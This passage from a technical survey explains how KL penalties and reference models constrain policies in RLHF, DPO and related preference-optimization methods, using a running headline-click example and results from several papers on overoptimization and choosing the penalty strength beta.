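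The prior is also a distribution over responses, not over possible reward functions. Bayesian inference about the rewards would treat C's click rate as uncertain and reduce that uncertainty as clicks accumulated. Here the score is treated as known, so C's posterior probability is 0.016 whether its score of 1.0 comes from one click or a thousand.

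## The implicit reference constraint in direct preference optimization

DPO aims for the same exponentially tilted policy as RLHF, but it uses supervised learning on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or generating new responses during training. The reference model appears only in the loss function, where it constrains the policy less reliably than an explicit KL penalty.

### Deriving the loss

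Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the solution of the reverse-KL objective,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Computing this policy directly would require Z(x), a sum over every possible response. They instead solve the equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

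Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. What remains is β times the log-ratio gap

ρ = log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

Replacing π* with the policy in training and maximizing the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss, which is the average of

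−log σ(βρ)

over the comparisons. The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, and neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy depend on that constant.

A gradient step raises log π(y⁺|x) and lowers log π(y⁻|x), with weight βσ(−βρ). The weight is β/2 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, and shrinks as the policy separates the two responses more clearly. In the original DPO experiments, a version without this weighting could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

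In the headline example, if β = 1, the rewards are the true click rates and many annotators compare A with B, the loss is lowest at ρ = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. B is then 0.56 times as likely as A. The tilted policy has the same ratio, 0.35 to 0.63, which confirms the algebra.

The DPO loss includes log ratios between the policy and the reference model only for responses in the data. It never includes a KL divergence, which would average over all the responses the policy might generate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the usual view that DPO builds in the KL constraint implicitly through the reference model. This is true at the optimum if the comparisons determine the reward differences between all responses.

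### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which an annotator preferred B to A, and the reference is the logging policy, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01.

| Policy (A, B, C) | ρ | Loss at β = 1 | Reverse KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 1.57 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.03, 0.06, 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.19 | 3.92 | 0.15 |

Both policies make B twice as likely as A, and the loss depends only on that ratio, so their losses are equal. They remain equal when β changes, because β multiplies the same gap for both policies. A KL penalty with β = 1 would be 3.5 higher for the second policy than for the first.

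RLHF has no data on C in this case either, so the reward model's score for C is a guess. But if scores lie between 0 and 1, the exact RLHF solution with β = 1 can't raise C's probability above 0.027, whatever the guess. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.996. The explicit penalty therefore protects against a bad guess only if β is large enough relative to the range of the scores.

Whether DPO training would reach the second policy depends on the model. If each headline has its own parameter, gradient descent raises B's parameter, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability then never exceeds 0.011. In a language model, all responses share parameters, so training on a comparison between A and B can also change C's probability.

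### Unanimous preferences

The constraint can fail even for responses in the data. If a share q of annotators prefers B to A, the DPO loss is lowest at ρ = log[q/(1 − q)]/β, which grows without limit as q approaches 1. Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that when annotators always prefer one response, the optimal policy gives the other zero probability for every value of β.

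Small samples make this a common problem. Even if 80 percent of annotators would prefer B, three labels will all favor B about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. In theory RLHF has the same problem, because the best-fitting reward difference is also infinite. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits and gives finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, though stopping training early can help.

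Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from the policy that produced the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force when preferences are unanimous. The IPO loss takes each pair in both orders and sets the target for the log-ratio gap to 1/β if the first response won and 0 if it lost. For a comparison with gap ρ, the two orders together contribute

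(ρ − 1/β)² + (−ρ)² = 2[ρ − 1/(2β)]² + constant.

The loss therefore pulls ρ toward a finite margin of 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1.

| Share preferring B | Best ρ for DPO | Best ρ for IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.574 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.80 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.00 | Infinite | 5.0 |

IPO doesn't solve the problem with C. At β = 0.32 its target margin is 1.57, so both policies in the earlier example reach the lowest possible loss. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum, but only among policies that can produce the same set of responses as the policy that generated the data.

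### Squared gaps in place of a divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show how such losses regularize the policy at all. They consider losses of the form f(βρ) with f convex. DPO uses the logistic loss and IPO the squared loss (βρ − 1)², where β is twice the β of Azar and colleagues. A third method, SLiC, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βρ). If f is smooth, then near the reference, where ρ is small,

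E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0)β E[ρ] + ½f″(0)β² E[ρ²].

Because f′(0) is negative, the second term favors policies that raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The third term is the implicit constraint, and it penalizes large gaps in either direction. Its strength relative to the second term is proportional to β|f″(0)/f′(0)|, where |f″(0)/f′(0)| is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO uses the logistic loss, so it needs twice as large a β as the squared loss to get the same regularization near the reference.

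Tang and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the average ½ρ² points in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL if both responses in each pair are fresh samples from the policy. With responses from a fixed dataset, the two directions can differ. In the single-comparison example, ½ρ² is 1.24 under both policies, but their KL values differ almost tenfold.

In measurements taken while training a model to summarize text, the squared gap and the KL rose together when β was large. When β was small, the squared gap grew quickly and its relation to the KL became much weaker. Since training starts at the reference, the implicit constraint works best early on and weakens as the policy moves away.

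### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Song and colleagues formalized this weakness in a theorem about coverage. They assume that the reference model produced the responses and that DPO's implicit rewards are nearly correct on average over those responses. In their counterexample, the reference model produces only two of three possible responses. If the implicit rewards of those two are each too low by e, the policy gives each exp(−e/β) times its optimal probability, and the third response gets the rest. With β = 0.1 and e of only 0.01, the third response gets 9.5 percent of the probability. The reference model never produces it, so the reverse KL is infinite.

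RLHF avoids this when the reward model's scores are bounded. The optimal policy's penalized reward is at least as high as that of the reference model, whose penalty is zero, so the penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) can't exceed the gain in estimated reward. If all scores lie between −R and R, the divergence is at most 2R/β. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit because it contains the logarithm of a probability ratio. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could also fail in their example if the reward model gave the third response an unbounded score, but they rule this out because developers usually clip or normalize the scores.

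The guarantees for DPO and RLHF both multiply the typical reward error by a coverage ratio. For DPO it is the largest ratio over all policies, and for RLHF it is the largest over policies within a certain KL of the reference. In the main example, the ratio is 100 over all policies and about 36 over policies within 1 nat (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The difference can be far larger for language models, which give many responses extremely small probabilities. The theorem shows that a policy can be bad even if its implicit rewards are accurate on the reference model's responses, but it doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

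As a remedy, Song and colleagues proposed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It adds an explicit reverse-KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates that penalty from new responses, which need no human labels. They compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
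| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

DPO and HyPO used the same comparisons, so HyPO's added penalty is the likely cause of the improvement. For the smaller model, the difference in win rate is less than twice the standard deviation across three runs. HyPO's win rate was below published results for PPO, and its sampling makes it more complex than DPO. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter chat model, DPO lowered the score on a conversation benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, whereas HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

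### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Under all three losses, quality rose and then fell, as it does in RLHF. Runs with a weak constraint peaked after a quarter of the first epoch. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO kept the KL lower than DPO and SLiC did, and its quality deteriorated less.

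Overoptimization was hard to detect from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked pairs of responses had almost no relation to the policy's win rate, and a lower loss didn't predict better responses either. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the overoptimization.

The paper's explanation is that the comparisons do not determine a unique policy. If one annotator prefers the first of three responses to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and no one compares the third with either, then policies that give the three responses probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both minimize the DPO loss. In a small experiment with a single comparison between two sequences, all three losses moved probability to sequences not in the data.

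To see how this happens in the headline example, suppose the model represents each headline by one feature, its sensationalism, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and training adjusts only the weight on that feature. The data again consist of one comparison, in which B beat A.

| ρ | A | B | C | Loss at β = 1 | Reverse KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.48 |
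| 1.57 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 3.37 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 1.99 | 0.40 |
| 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 3.27 | 0.24 |

The loss falls throughout, but the true reward rises only at first. The model has learned from B's win to favor sensational headlines, including C, which no annotator has seen.

### Falling likelihood of preferred responses

In the same example, B's probability peaks at 0.63 and then falls, although B is the preferred response. The loss keeps decreasing because A's probability falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and several groups have observed it in language models trained with DPO.

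One explanation for why preferred responses become less likely during training is that the reference model is commonly fine-tuned on them first. If the reference then reproduces their distribution, the average log ratio over preferred responses is the negative forward KL, −KL(π_ref‖π). This starts at zero and can only become negative, so any change in the policy must make the preferred responses less likely on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared this quantity with win rates and found the familiar pattern, with win rates rising at first as preferred responses became less likely, then falling as the decline continued.

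Song and colleagues object that, more realistically, the reference model produces both responses in a pair, so the preferred ones are not typical of its output. They attribute the decline to generalization. In their example, the reference model gives three responses equal probability, and the features of the second lie halfway between those of the other two. If annotators compare only the second and third and prefer the second, a linear model also learns to favor the first. At one point in training the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so both responses in the data have become less likely. This is what the developer wants if the unseen first response really is the best.

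The sensational headlines follow the same pattern, except that the unseen response is the worst of the three. You can't tell which case applies from the loss or from the falling likelihood of B. Adding a fine-tuning term on the preferred responses can stop the decline, but it also limits useful generalization.

### Changing the loss or dropping the reference

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyzed which of these design choices matter. They treat each method as a minimization problem, without relying on the inversion that leads to DPO. Their theorem bounds the KL divergence from the best policy to the learned one, and the bound is tighter if the loss curves strongly around its minimum. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the second derivative of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at a scaled gap βρ of 0 to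 0.007 at a gap of 5, so even large errors in large gaps barely change the logistic loss.

In their test on a summarization benchmark, the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss. Tang and colleagues had found that several losses, including these two, reached about the same quality once each had a suitable β, so the squared loss's advantage may depend partly on tuning.

Agarwal and colleagues also assume only that the data cover the best policy. Their result is consistent with Song and colleagues' because it requires bounded log probabilities, which excludes the infinite divergence in Song's counterexample. Agarwal's coverage condition also fails when the data contain only one comparison between A and B, because the best policy under a KL penalty still writes C occasionally.

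Another design choice is whether to compare the policy with a reference at all. Reference-free methods replace π_ref in the loss with a constant, so the gap becomes log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x). SimPO (Meng et al., 2024) does this, divides each log probability by the response's length, and adds a target margin. Reference-free methods save memory and computation because they don't run a second model during training.

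Dropping the reference changes which policy minimizes the loss. With β = 1, correct rewards and plenty of comparisons between all three headlines, a reference-free logistic loss assigns probabilities of 0.32, 0.44 and 0.24 to A, B and C. That policy is worth 0.46, less than the logging policy, while DPO's is worth 0.50. With β = 0.1, the reference-free policy is worth 0.68 and DPO's 0.67, so the reference hardly matters when the rewards are correct and β is small.

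On the summarization benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that dropping the reference made the policy slightly but consistently worse. The difference may have been small partly because training still starts from a fine-tuned model and usually stops early. They count early stopping as a constraint too, since it limits how far the parameters can move.

### Comparisons from another model

Developers often reuse public preference data whose responses came from neither the reference model nor the model in training. If μ is the policy that wrote those responses, the coverage ratio of the learned policy splits into two factors:

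π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] × [π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x)].

An explicit KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves from the reference. If the comparisons come from a system that writes headline A 1 percent of the time, then before training starts the reference is 70 times as likely as that system to write it. With such a mismatch, staying near the reference in RLHF may still preserve fluency and variety, but it doesn't keep the policy near the responses on which developers trained the reward model.

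For DPO, the effect of μ depends on how much the comparisons cover. With unlimited comparisons of all responses and a correct Bradley–Terry model, μ makes no difference, and the best policy is still the tilted reference. If there are few comparisons, the loss constrains the policy only on responses sampled from μ. For example, if annotators compare only headlines B and C, DPO determines the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of A, the headline the reference produces most often.

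Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that produced the responses as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, they first fine-tune a reference on the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the data, but it still differs from the model that produced them. If the logging policy writes both headlines in each pair and annotators choose according to the true click rates, the preferred headlines are A, B and C in proportions of 0.67, 0.32 and 0.008. Fine-tuning on them shifts the reference toward B, and the DPO loss then uses the same preferences a second time.

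### Importance weights for comparisons

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, bring the weights of bandit learning into DPO. They multiply the loss for each comparison by

w = [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] × [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

If the reference model generated both responses and can generate every response the policy can, the weighted average has the same expected value as an average over fresh pairs from the current policy. The squared gap then gives the gradient of the reverse KL without new sampling.

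Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a bandit with four actions. With strong regularization, the gradient of the ordinary squared gap pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. With weak regularization, this agreement dropped and could even reverse, while the weighted gradient stayed closely aligned with the KL gradient. In language model experiments, they report less overoptimization and better results than other regularized versions of DPO, especially when β is small.

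The weights also bring back the problems of bandit learning. In the single-comparison example, the pair has a weight of 0.89 under the policy (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) but 0.009 under (0.03, 0.06, 0.91). Once the policy has moved to C, the comparison has almost no influence, so it neither pushes the policy further away nor pulls it back. Only comparisons that include C could pull it back, and only 2 percent of pairs from the reference do. A pair of B and C would have a weight of 19 under the second policy, so the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted records, as it did for the single display of C in the log. For long responses the weights can become extreme, since a ratio of 1.05 per token grows to about 130 over 100 tokens.

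Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, as in bandit learning. The cap most affects responses that the policy now favors much more than the reference does. The correction also assumes that the reference produced the data. For responses from another model, the denominators should be that model's probabilities, which preference datasets usually don't record. A developer could estimate them by fitting a model to all the responses, much as London and Sandler fitted a logging policy to recorded actions. But errors in the estimated probabilities of rare responses would cause large errors in the weights.

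## How strong the penalty should be

The right value of β depends on the scale of the reward and on the kind of error the penalty has to limit. No theory gives a value that works across tasks, so developers usually try several and judge the resulting policies. In offline learning, they must judge them using the same limited data they used for training.

### Reward per nat

The reverse-KL objective subtracts β KL(π‖π_ref) from the expected reward, so a policy must gain β in estimated reward to offset each additional nat of divergence. If the website counted every click as two points, all rewards would double. This would halve the effective penalty, and β would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.2 to produce the same policy as before.

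Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the reference model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. In the headline example, the estimated rewards have a standard deviation of 0.145 under the logging policy, so after the same rescaling β would have to rise from 0.2 to 1.4 to give the same policy. In DPO, the reward scale depends on how much annotators agree, because reward differences are log-odds of preference. If 80 percent prefer B to A, the log-odds are 1.39. If half the annotators chose at random instead, the share would fall to 65 percent and the log-odds to 0.62, and the same β would keep the policy much closer to the reference.

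Response length matters as well. Because the divergence adds up over tokens, the same β allows less change per token in a long response.

The next table gives the exact solution for the headline log at several values of β. The last column shows what the policy would earn if C's score were its true click rate of 0.1 instead of 1.0.

| β | A | B | C | True reward | True reward with C scored correctly |
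|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.026 | 0.518 | 0.527 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.091 | 0.550 | 0.594 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.668 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.933 | 0.140 | 0.698 |

With the wrong score, the true reward peaks at 0.55 when β is about 0.19. With the correct score, any penalty reduces clicks. If the wrong score for C were 0.8, the best β would be about 0.09. The website can't determine the best β from its own estimates, because the best value depends on how wrong those estimates are.

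The two possible mistakes also differ in how much reward they lose. A penalty that is far too strong returns the site to the logging policy, which falls 0.066 short of the best result in the sweep. One that is far too weak falls 0.45 short. When London and Sandler varied their penalty weight over six orders of magnitude, the learned policy's reward approached the logging policy's as the weight grew, whereas ordinary L2 regularization pulled it down to that of random choice. If the logging policy is decent, a β that is too large is safer than one that is too small.

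### Sampling noise and a wrong model

C's score is wrong because of one lucky click. With 1,000 visits, C would appear about ten times, and the chance of at least seven clicks in ten displays is about 1 in 110,000. A penalty against sampling noise should therefore weaken as data accumulates. London and Sandler's PAC-Bayesian weight is of order 1/n, so ten times as many records reduce it to a tenth. A fixed weight would correspond to a prior whose variance shrinks like 1/n, and they point out that their bound is then vacuous.

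Now suppose the site predicts click rates as a linear function of the headlines' sensationalism scores, which are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. A least-squares fit to unlimited visits from the logging policy predicts 0.41 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.88 for C. These predictions are nearly right for A and B, which make up 99 percent of the visits, but far too high for C. The best β is about 0.15, whether the log has ten thousand visits or ten million. Without a penalty, the site would show only C and get a click rate of 0.1.

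More data of the same kind won't change this. Data from a policy that showed the three headlines equally often would lower C's predicted rate to 0.25, but the line would then rank A above B. The site needs a model that can represent a click rate that rises and then falls, and the penalty shouldn't drop to zero until it has one.

A penalty that guards against both kinds of error would shrink toward a positive minimum as the number of records grows. This follows from the examples rather than from an experiment, and the minimum is unknown unless someone measures the model's error on actions outside the data.

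Even limits that come from the data may loosen slowly as more data is collected. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, 500 times as many comparisons roughly double the useful KL. With their normally distributed rewards, the tilted policy's KL is σ²/(2β²), so the best β would fall by only about 30 percent.

### Choosing β from the log

Developers of supervised models usually choose a regularization weight on held-out data. London and Sandler did the same with logged data, dividing each log into five parts, training on four, and estimating the reward on the fifth with clipped importance weights. They tried regularization weights at powers of ten from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³. With a prior variance of 1, their formula gives a weight of 0.0017 for the clothing images, so they tried only weaker penalties than the theory suggests.

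Held-out bandit data lacks the rewards of actions that the logging policy didn't take, so validation needs importance weights too. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) argues that ordinary cross-validation can't be used to compare estimators, because measuring an estimator's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem.

Inverse-propensity estimates are noisiest for the weakest penalties. On a fresh log of 100 visits, their standard deviation is 0.05 for the policy trained with β = 1, 0.08 for β = 0.2 and 0.29 for β = 0.05. Choosing β by the highest estimate therefore tends to favor small values, because the policies furthest from the logging policy are the most likely to be greatly overestimated.

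Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tested hyperparameter search in a simulation with ten actions. They used 1,000 records for training and 1,000 for validation, and searched through 1,000 settings, including the type of reward model and how sharply the policy favored high predicted rewards. The validation estimate of the reward, which was unbiased for any fixed policy, rose throughout the search. With a moderately good logging policy, the true reward didn't improve. With a very good one, the search ended with a policy significantly worse than the logging policy, although the search had started from the logging policy.

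This is another case of the optimizer's curse, this time in choosing hyperparameter settings rather than headlines. Saito and Nomura also found that, with the very good logging policy, random search found a better policy than an adaptive algorithm, even though the adaptive algorithm reached higher validation estimates. The adaptive algorithm had sampled more settings whose performance was greatly overestimated. They propose a more conservative validation objective and a regularizer based on imitation, which apply remedies for overfitting in training to the choice of hyperparameters.

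*Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) reports more encouraging results with held-out data. Its procedure uses an unbiased estimator on a validation set to choose an estimator for one given policy, and it outperformed earlier selection methods on nine real data sets. But the paper leaves policy learning to future work, because the chosen settings would have to work for every policy the learner might consider, and tuning for the worst case could be too conservative.

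### Choosing β by trying the policies

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner's value estimates are a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that they were too high on every task tested. On simulated humanoid robots, the estimates ranked the policy from D4PG, an unconstrained algorithm, as the best when it was actually the worst. The estimates were much more useful for two methods that stay close to the behavior policy, and using them to choose those methods' settings often produced a policy nearly as good as the best available. A strong constraint therefore also makes the other settings easier to tune. But developers can't use the estimates to decide how far to relax the constraint, because the estimates become less reliable as it weakens.

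Researchers often choose the penalty strength β by testing policies in the real environment or a simulator, as Wu and colleagues did in the BRAC comparison. But a hospital can't try 30 treatment rules on patients to find a good value, and one tuned on another problem may not transfer.

RLHF developers have an easier task because they can generate responses and have people rate them before releasing a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports human ratings for a range of penalty weights. Weights of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and weights around 0.01 to 0.02 gave the best. Human raters can detect reward model errors that don't show up in the model's own scores, unless the raters share those errors.

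### Aiming for a divergence

Instead of fixing β, a developer can fix how far the policy should move. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. The exact solution is the same for every seed, so those runs can't all have reached it. Their controller computes the relative error

e_t = clip[(KL(π_t‖π_ref) − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2]

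and then sets

β_{t+1} = β_t(1 + 0.1 e_t).

The controller raises β when the divergence is above its target and lowers β when it is below. With a target of 8 nats and a current divergence of 12, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises β by 2 percent. At that rate, β takes 35 updates to double. Ziegler and colleagues used the 8-nat target in one experiment with continuations of 24 tokens, which allows an average of a third of a nat per token.

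A KL target removes the dependence on reward scale, because if all rewards double, the controller eventually doubles β. But the developer still has to choose the target. In the headline example, 0.37 nats is close to the best target and 1.59 nats is too much, but the developer can't use the estimated rewards to tell which is better.

The controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO without KL control to PPO with a controller that started at β = 0.05. PPO without KL control reached a high score at a very high divergence, while the score with the controller began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes this fall to the policy having moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

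*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried initial weights between 0.2 and 0.4 for its controller and discarded every run whose final KL exceeded 20, because higher KL values had tended to go with repetitive text that exploited the reward. These weights are at least ten times those that worked best for InstructGPT, but the two rewards have different scales, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty was stricter.

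Lambert notes that adjusting β to keep the KL divergence near a target is older than RLHF on language models, since an early version of PPO doubled or halved β to do this. He says developers have since returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. One current training library fixes β at 0.05.

### Sweeps for DPO

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models that had already learned to follow instructions. Each served as its own reference. The training data contained 64,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's scores. To evaluate the models, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 804 instructions with its own answers, with a correction for length. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the Mistral model assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

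| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Pairs ranked correctly by Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text | 70.4% |

The best values are well below the 0.1 that earlier work on both models used, but close to the point of failure. For Tulu 2, halving the best β left the model worse than before training. The share of correctly ranked pairs kept rising as the answers got worse, so it can't be used to choose β.

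Liu and colleagues found that individual tokens accounted for part of the sensitivity. When β was small, a few tokens had probabilities far from the reference model's. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response had its probability reduced the most, so responses became longer. DPO constrains the response as a whole, and this didn't prevent extreme changes in single tokens.

The choice of β can change which method scores higher. ORPO, which uses no reference model, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. That is better than the 13.42 of an earlier DPO model trained from the same Mistral model with β = 0.1, but worse than the 16.25 that DPO reached with β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues chose β by the benchmark score itself, so the best scores slightly overstate performance. They also relied on an automated judge and didn't test larger models.

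A better reference model justifies a stronger penalty. When Liu and colleagues gave the Mistral model a stronger model from the same family as its reference, the best β rose to 1.0 and the score to 20.25, almost equal to the reference's own 20.55. With a strong reference, a large β makes the model adopt the reference's preferences between responses, so the model learns from the constraint itself. Llama 3 was the strongest of the models, but using it as Mistral's reference gave a best score of only 15.37, below what Mistral achieved with itself as the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must also have been trained similarly to the model, but they have no established measure of similarity.

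### Changing β after training

In principle, a developer who has trained one policy can obtain the policies for other values of β without further training. The log ratio between the tilted policy and the reference is r(y)/β minus a constant. Multiplying that log ratio by s = β/β′ gives r(y)/β′ minus another constant, so

π_β′(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−s) π_β(y)^s.

For example, starting with the headline policy for β = 0.2, setting s = 0.2 gives the policy for β = 1, and setting s = 2 gives the policy for β = 0.1. The website could compare several penalty strengths after a single training run, but it would still need a reliable way to judge them.

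For language models this is only an approximation. The formula applies to complete responses, and there are too many of them to normalize over. Applying it one token at a time ignores how each token affects the rewards of the continuations that follow. The formula also assumes that training reached the exact solution. Generation requires running both models. Values of s above 1 are riskier than values below 1 because they extrapolate beyond the trained policy. In the example, s = 2 raises C's probability from 0.09 to 0.38.

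### Moving the reference

Another way to loosen the constraint is to replace the reference during training. If each round solves the reverse-KL objective exactly with the same rewards and then makes the solution the next reference, k rounds give

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(k r(y)/β),

which is the ordinary solution with weight β/k. With β = 1, five rounds bring the website to the best part of the sweep, with a value of 0.55. After twenty rounds, C has a probability of 0.93 and the value is 0.14. Each round stays close to the last, but they all rely on the same wrong score. A moving reference therefore has to offer something beyond a weaker penalty, such as new value estimates, new data or easier optimization.

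Hu and colleagues re-estimate values in each round. Their offline method starts with the behavior policy, estimates the Q-values of the current policy, improves it under a KL penalty toward that same policy, and repeats. In a problem with a finite number of states and actions and exact values, they prove that for a suitable penalty weight the gap to the best policy within the data's support is at most

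(1/(1−γ)²) √(2 log|A|/t)

after t rounds, where |A| is the number of actions. Repeated rounds therefore allow stitching, which a single improvement of the behavior policy may not. The bound is loose, since with three actions and γ = 0.9 it takes about 2.2 million rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1. It also doesn't protect against noisy estimates. C is within the support of the headline log, so if the values come from that log, the method converges to showing C.

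In practice, Hu and colleagues had to add the original penalty back, because with neural networks each round takes only a few gradient steps and the errors build up from round to round. Their final objective splits the penalty, with weight λ on the moving reference and 1 − λ on the behavior policy. If the rounds converge, the moving reference equals the policy and its penalty disappears, so the penalty toward the behavior policy determines how far the policy finally moves. The moving penalty mainly slows the policy down along the way.

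*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a moving reference to DPO and similar losses. A soft update mixes a fraction of the trained model's parameters into the reference at every step, and a hard update copies the trained model into the reference at regular intervals. The paper's motivation is that the logistic loss flattens as the trained model separates the two responses in a pair. If both responses have meanwhile become less likely, the decline is hard to reverse. Resetting the reference returns the log-ratio gap to zero, where the loss has its greatest curvature.

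With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, hard updates raised DPO's score on the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used from 18.2 to 27.7, and soft updates raised IPO's from 14.4 to 29.5. Frequent updates hurt performance in a smaller summarization test. DPO with the reference replaced every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO in 47 percent of comparisons and lost in 42 percent, but with the reference replaced every 64 steps, it won only 30 percent and lost 60 percent.

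A weaker effective penalty could explain some of these gains, since Liu and colleagues improved DPO just by lowering β. To address this possibility, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared policies at equal KL from the initial model, and their methods still scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. This suggests that how a policy is trained matters, as well as how far it ends up from the initial model. However, the quality scores came from only 150 test prompts, which were chosen to be provocative.

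### Limits on each update

A moving reference resembles the trust regions of online reinforcement learning, such as PPO's clipping, which limit how far a policy may move in one update. Small updates can still add up to a large change. If 100 updates each move a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread by a KL of 0.01 in the same direction, the KL between the final and starting policies is 100, because KL grows with the square of the distance. In bandit learning from one fixed log, a moving reference is the same as a fixed one, because the logging policy is both the source of the data and the starting point of the only update. London and Sandler accordingly compare their penalty to a trust region.

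RLHF usually constrains the policy to stay close to both the initial model π₀ and the recent policy π_t. The penalty used by He and colleagues combines these constraints, giving a share α to π₀ and the rest to π_t. On their helpfulness task, standard PPO's responses beat the initial model's 81 percent of the time. With the combined penalty, PPO's responses won 88 percent of the time, or 90 percent when it also kept the clipping.

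They also derive a simpler algorithm that trains on the policy's own responses as if they were examples to imitate, with weights

[π₀(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^α exp(A(x, y)/β),

where A is the amount by which the response's reward exceeds the policy's average. The first factor carries the constraint. If the policy now writes headline C with probability 0.20 and the initial model with 0.01, the factor is 0.05 for α = 1, 0.22 for α = 0.5 and 0.74 for α = 0.1. A small α barely discounts a response that has become 20 times more likely, so it gives little protection if the score for C is wrong.

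### Training without the penalty

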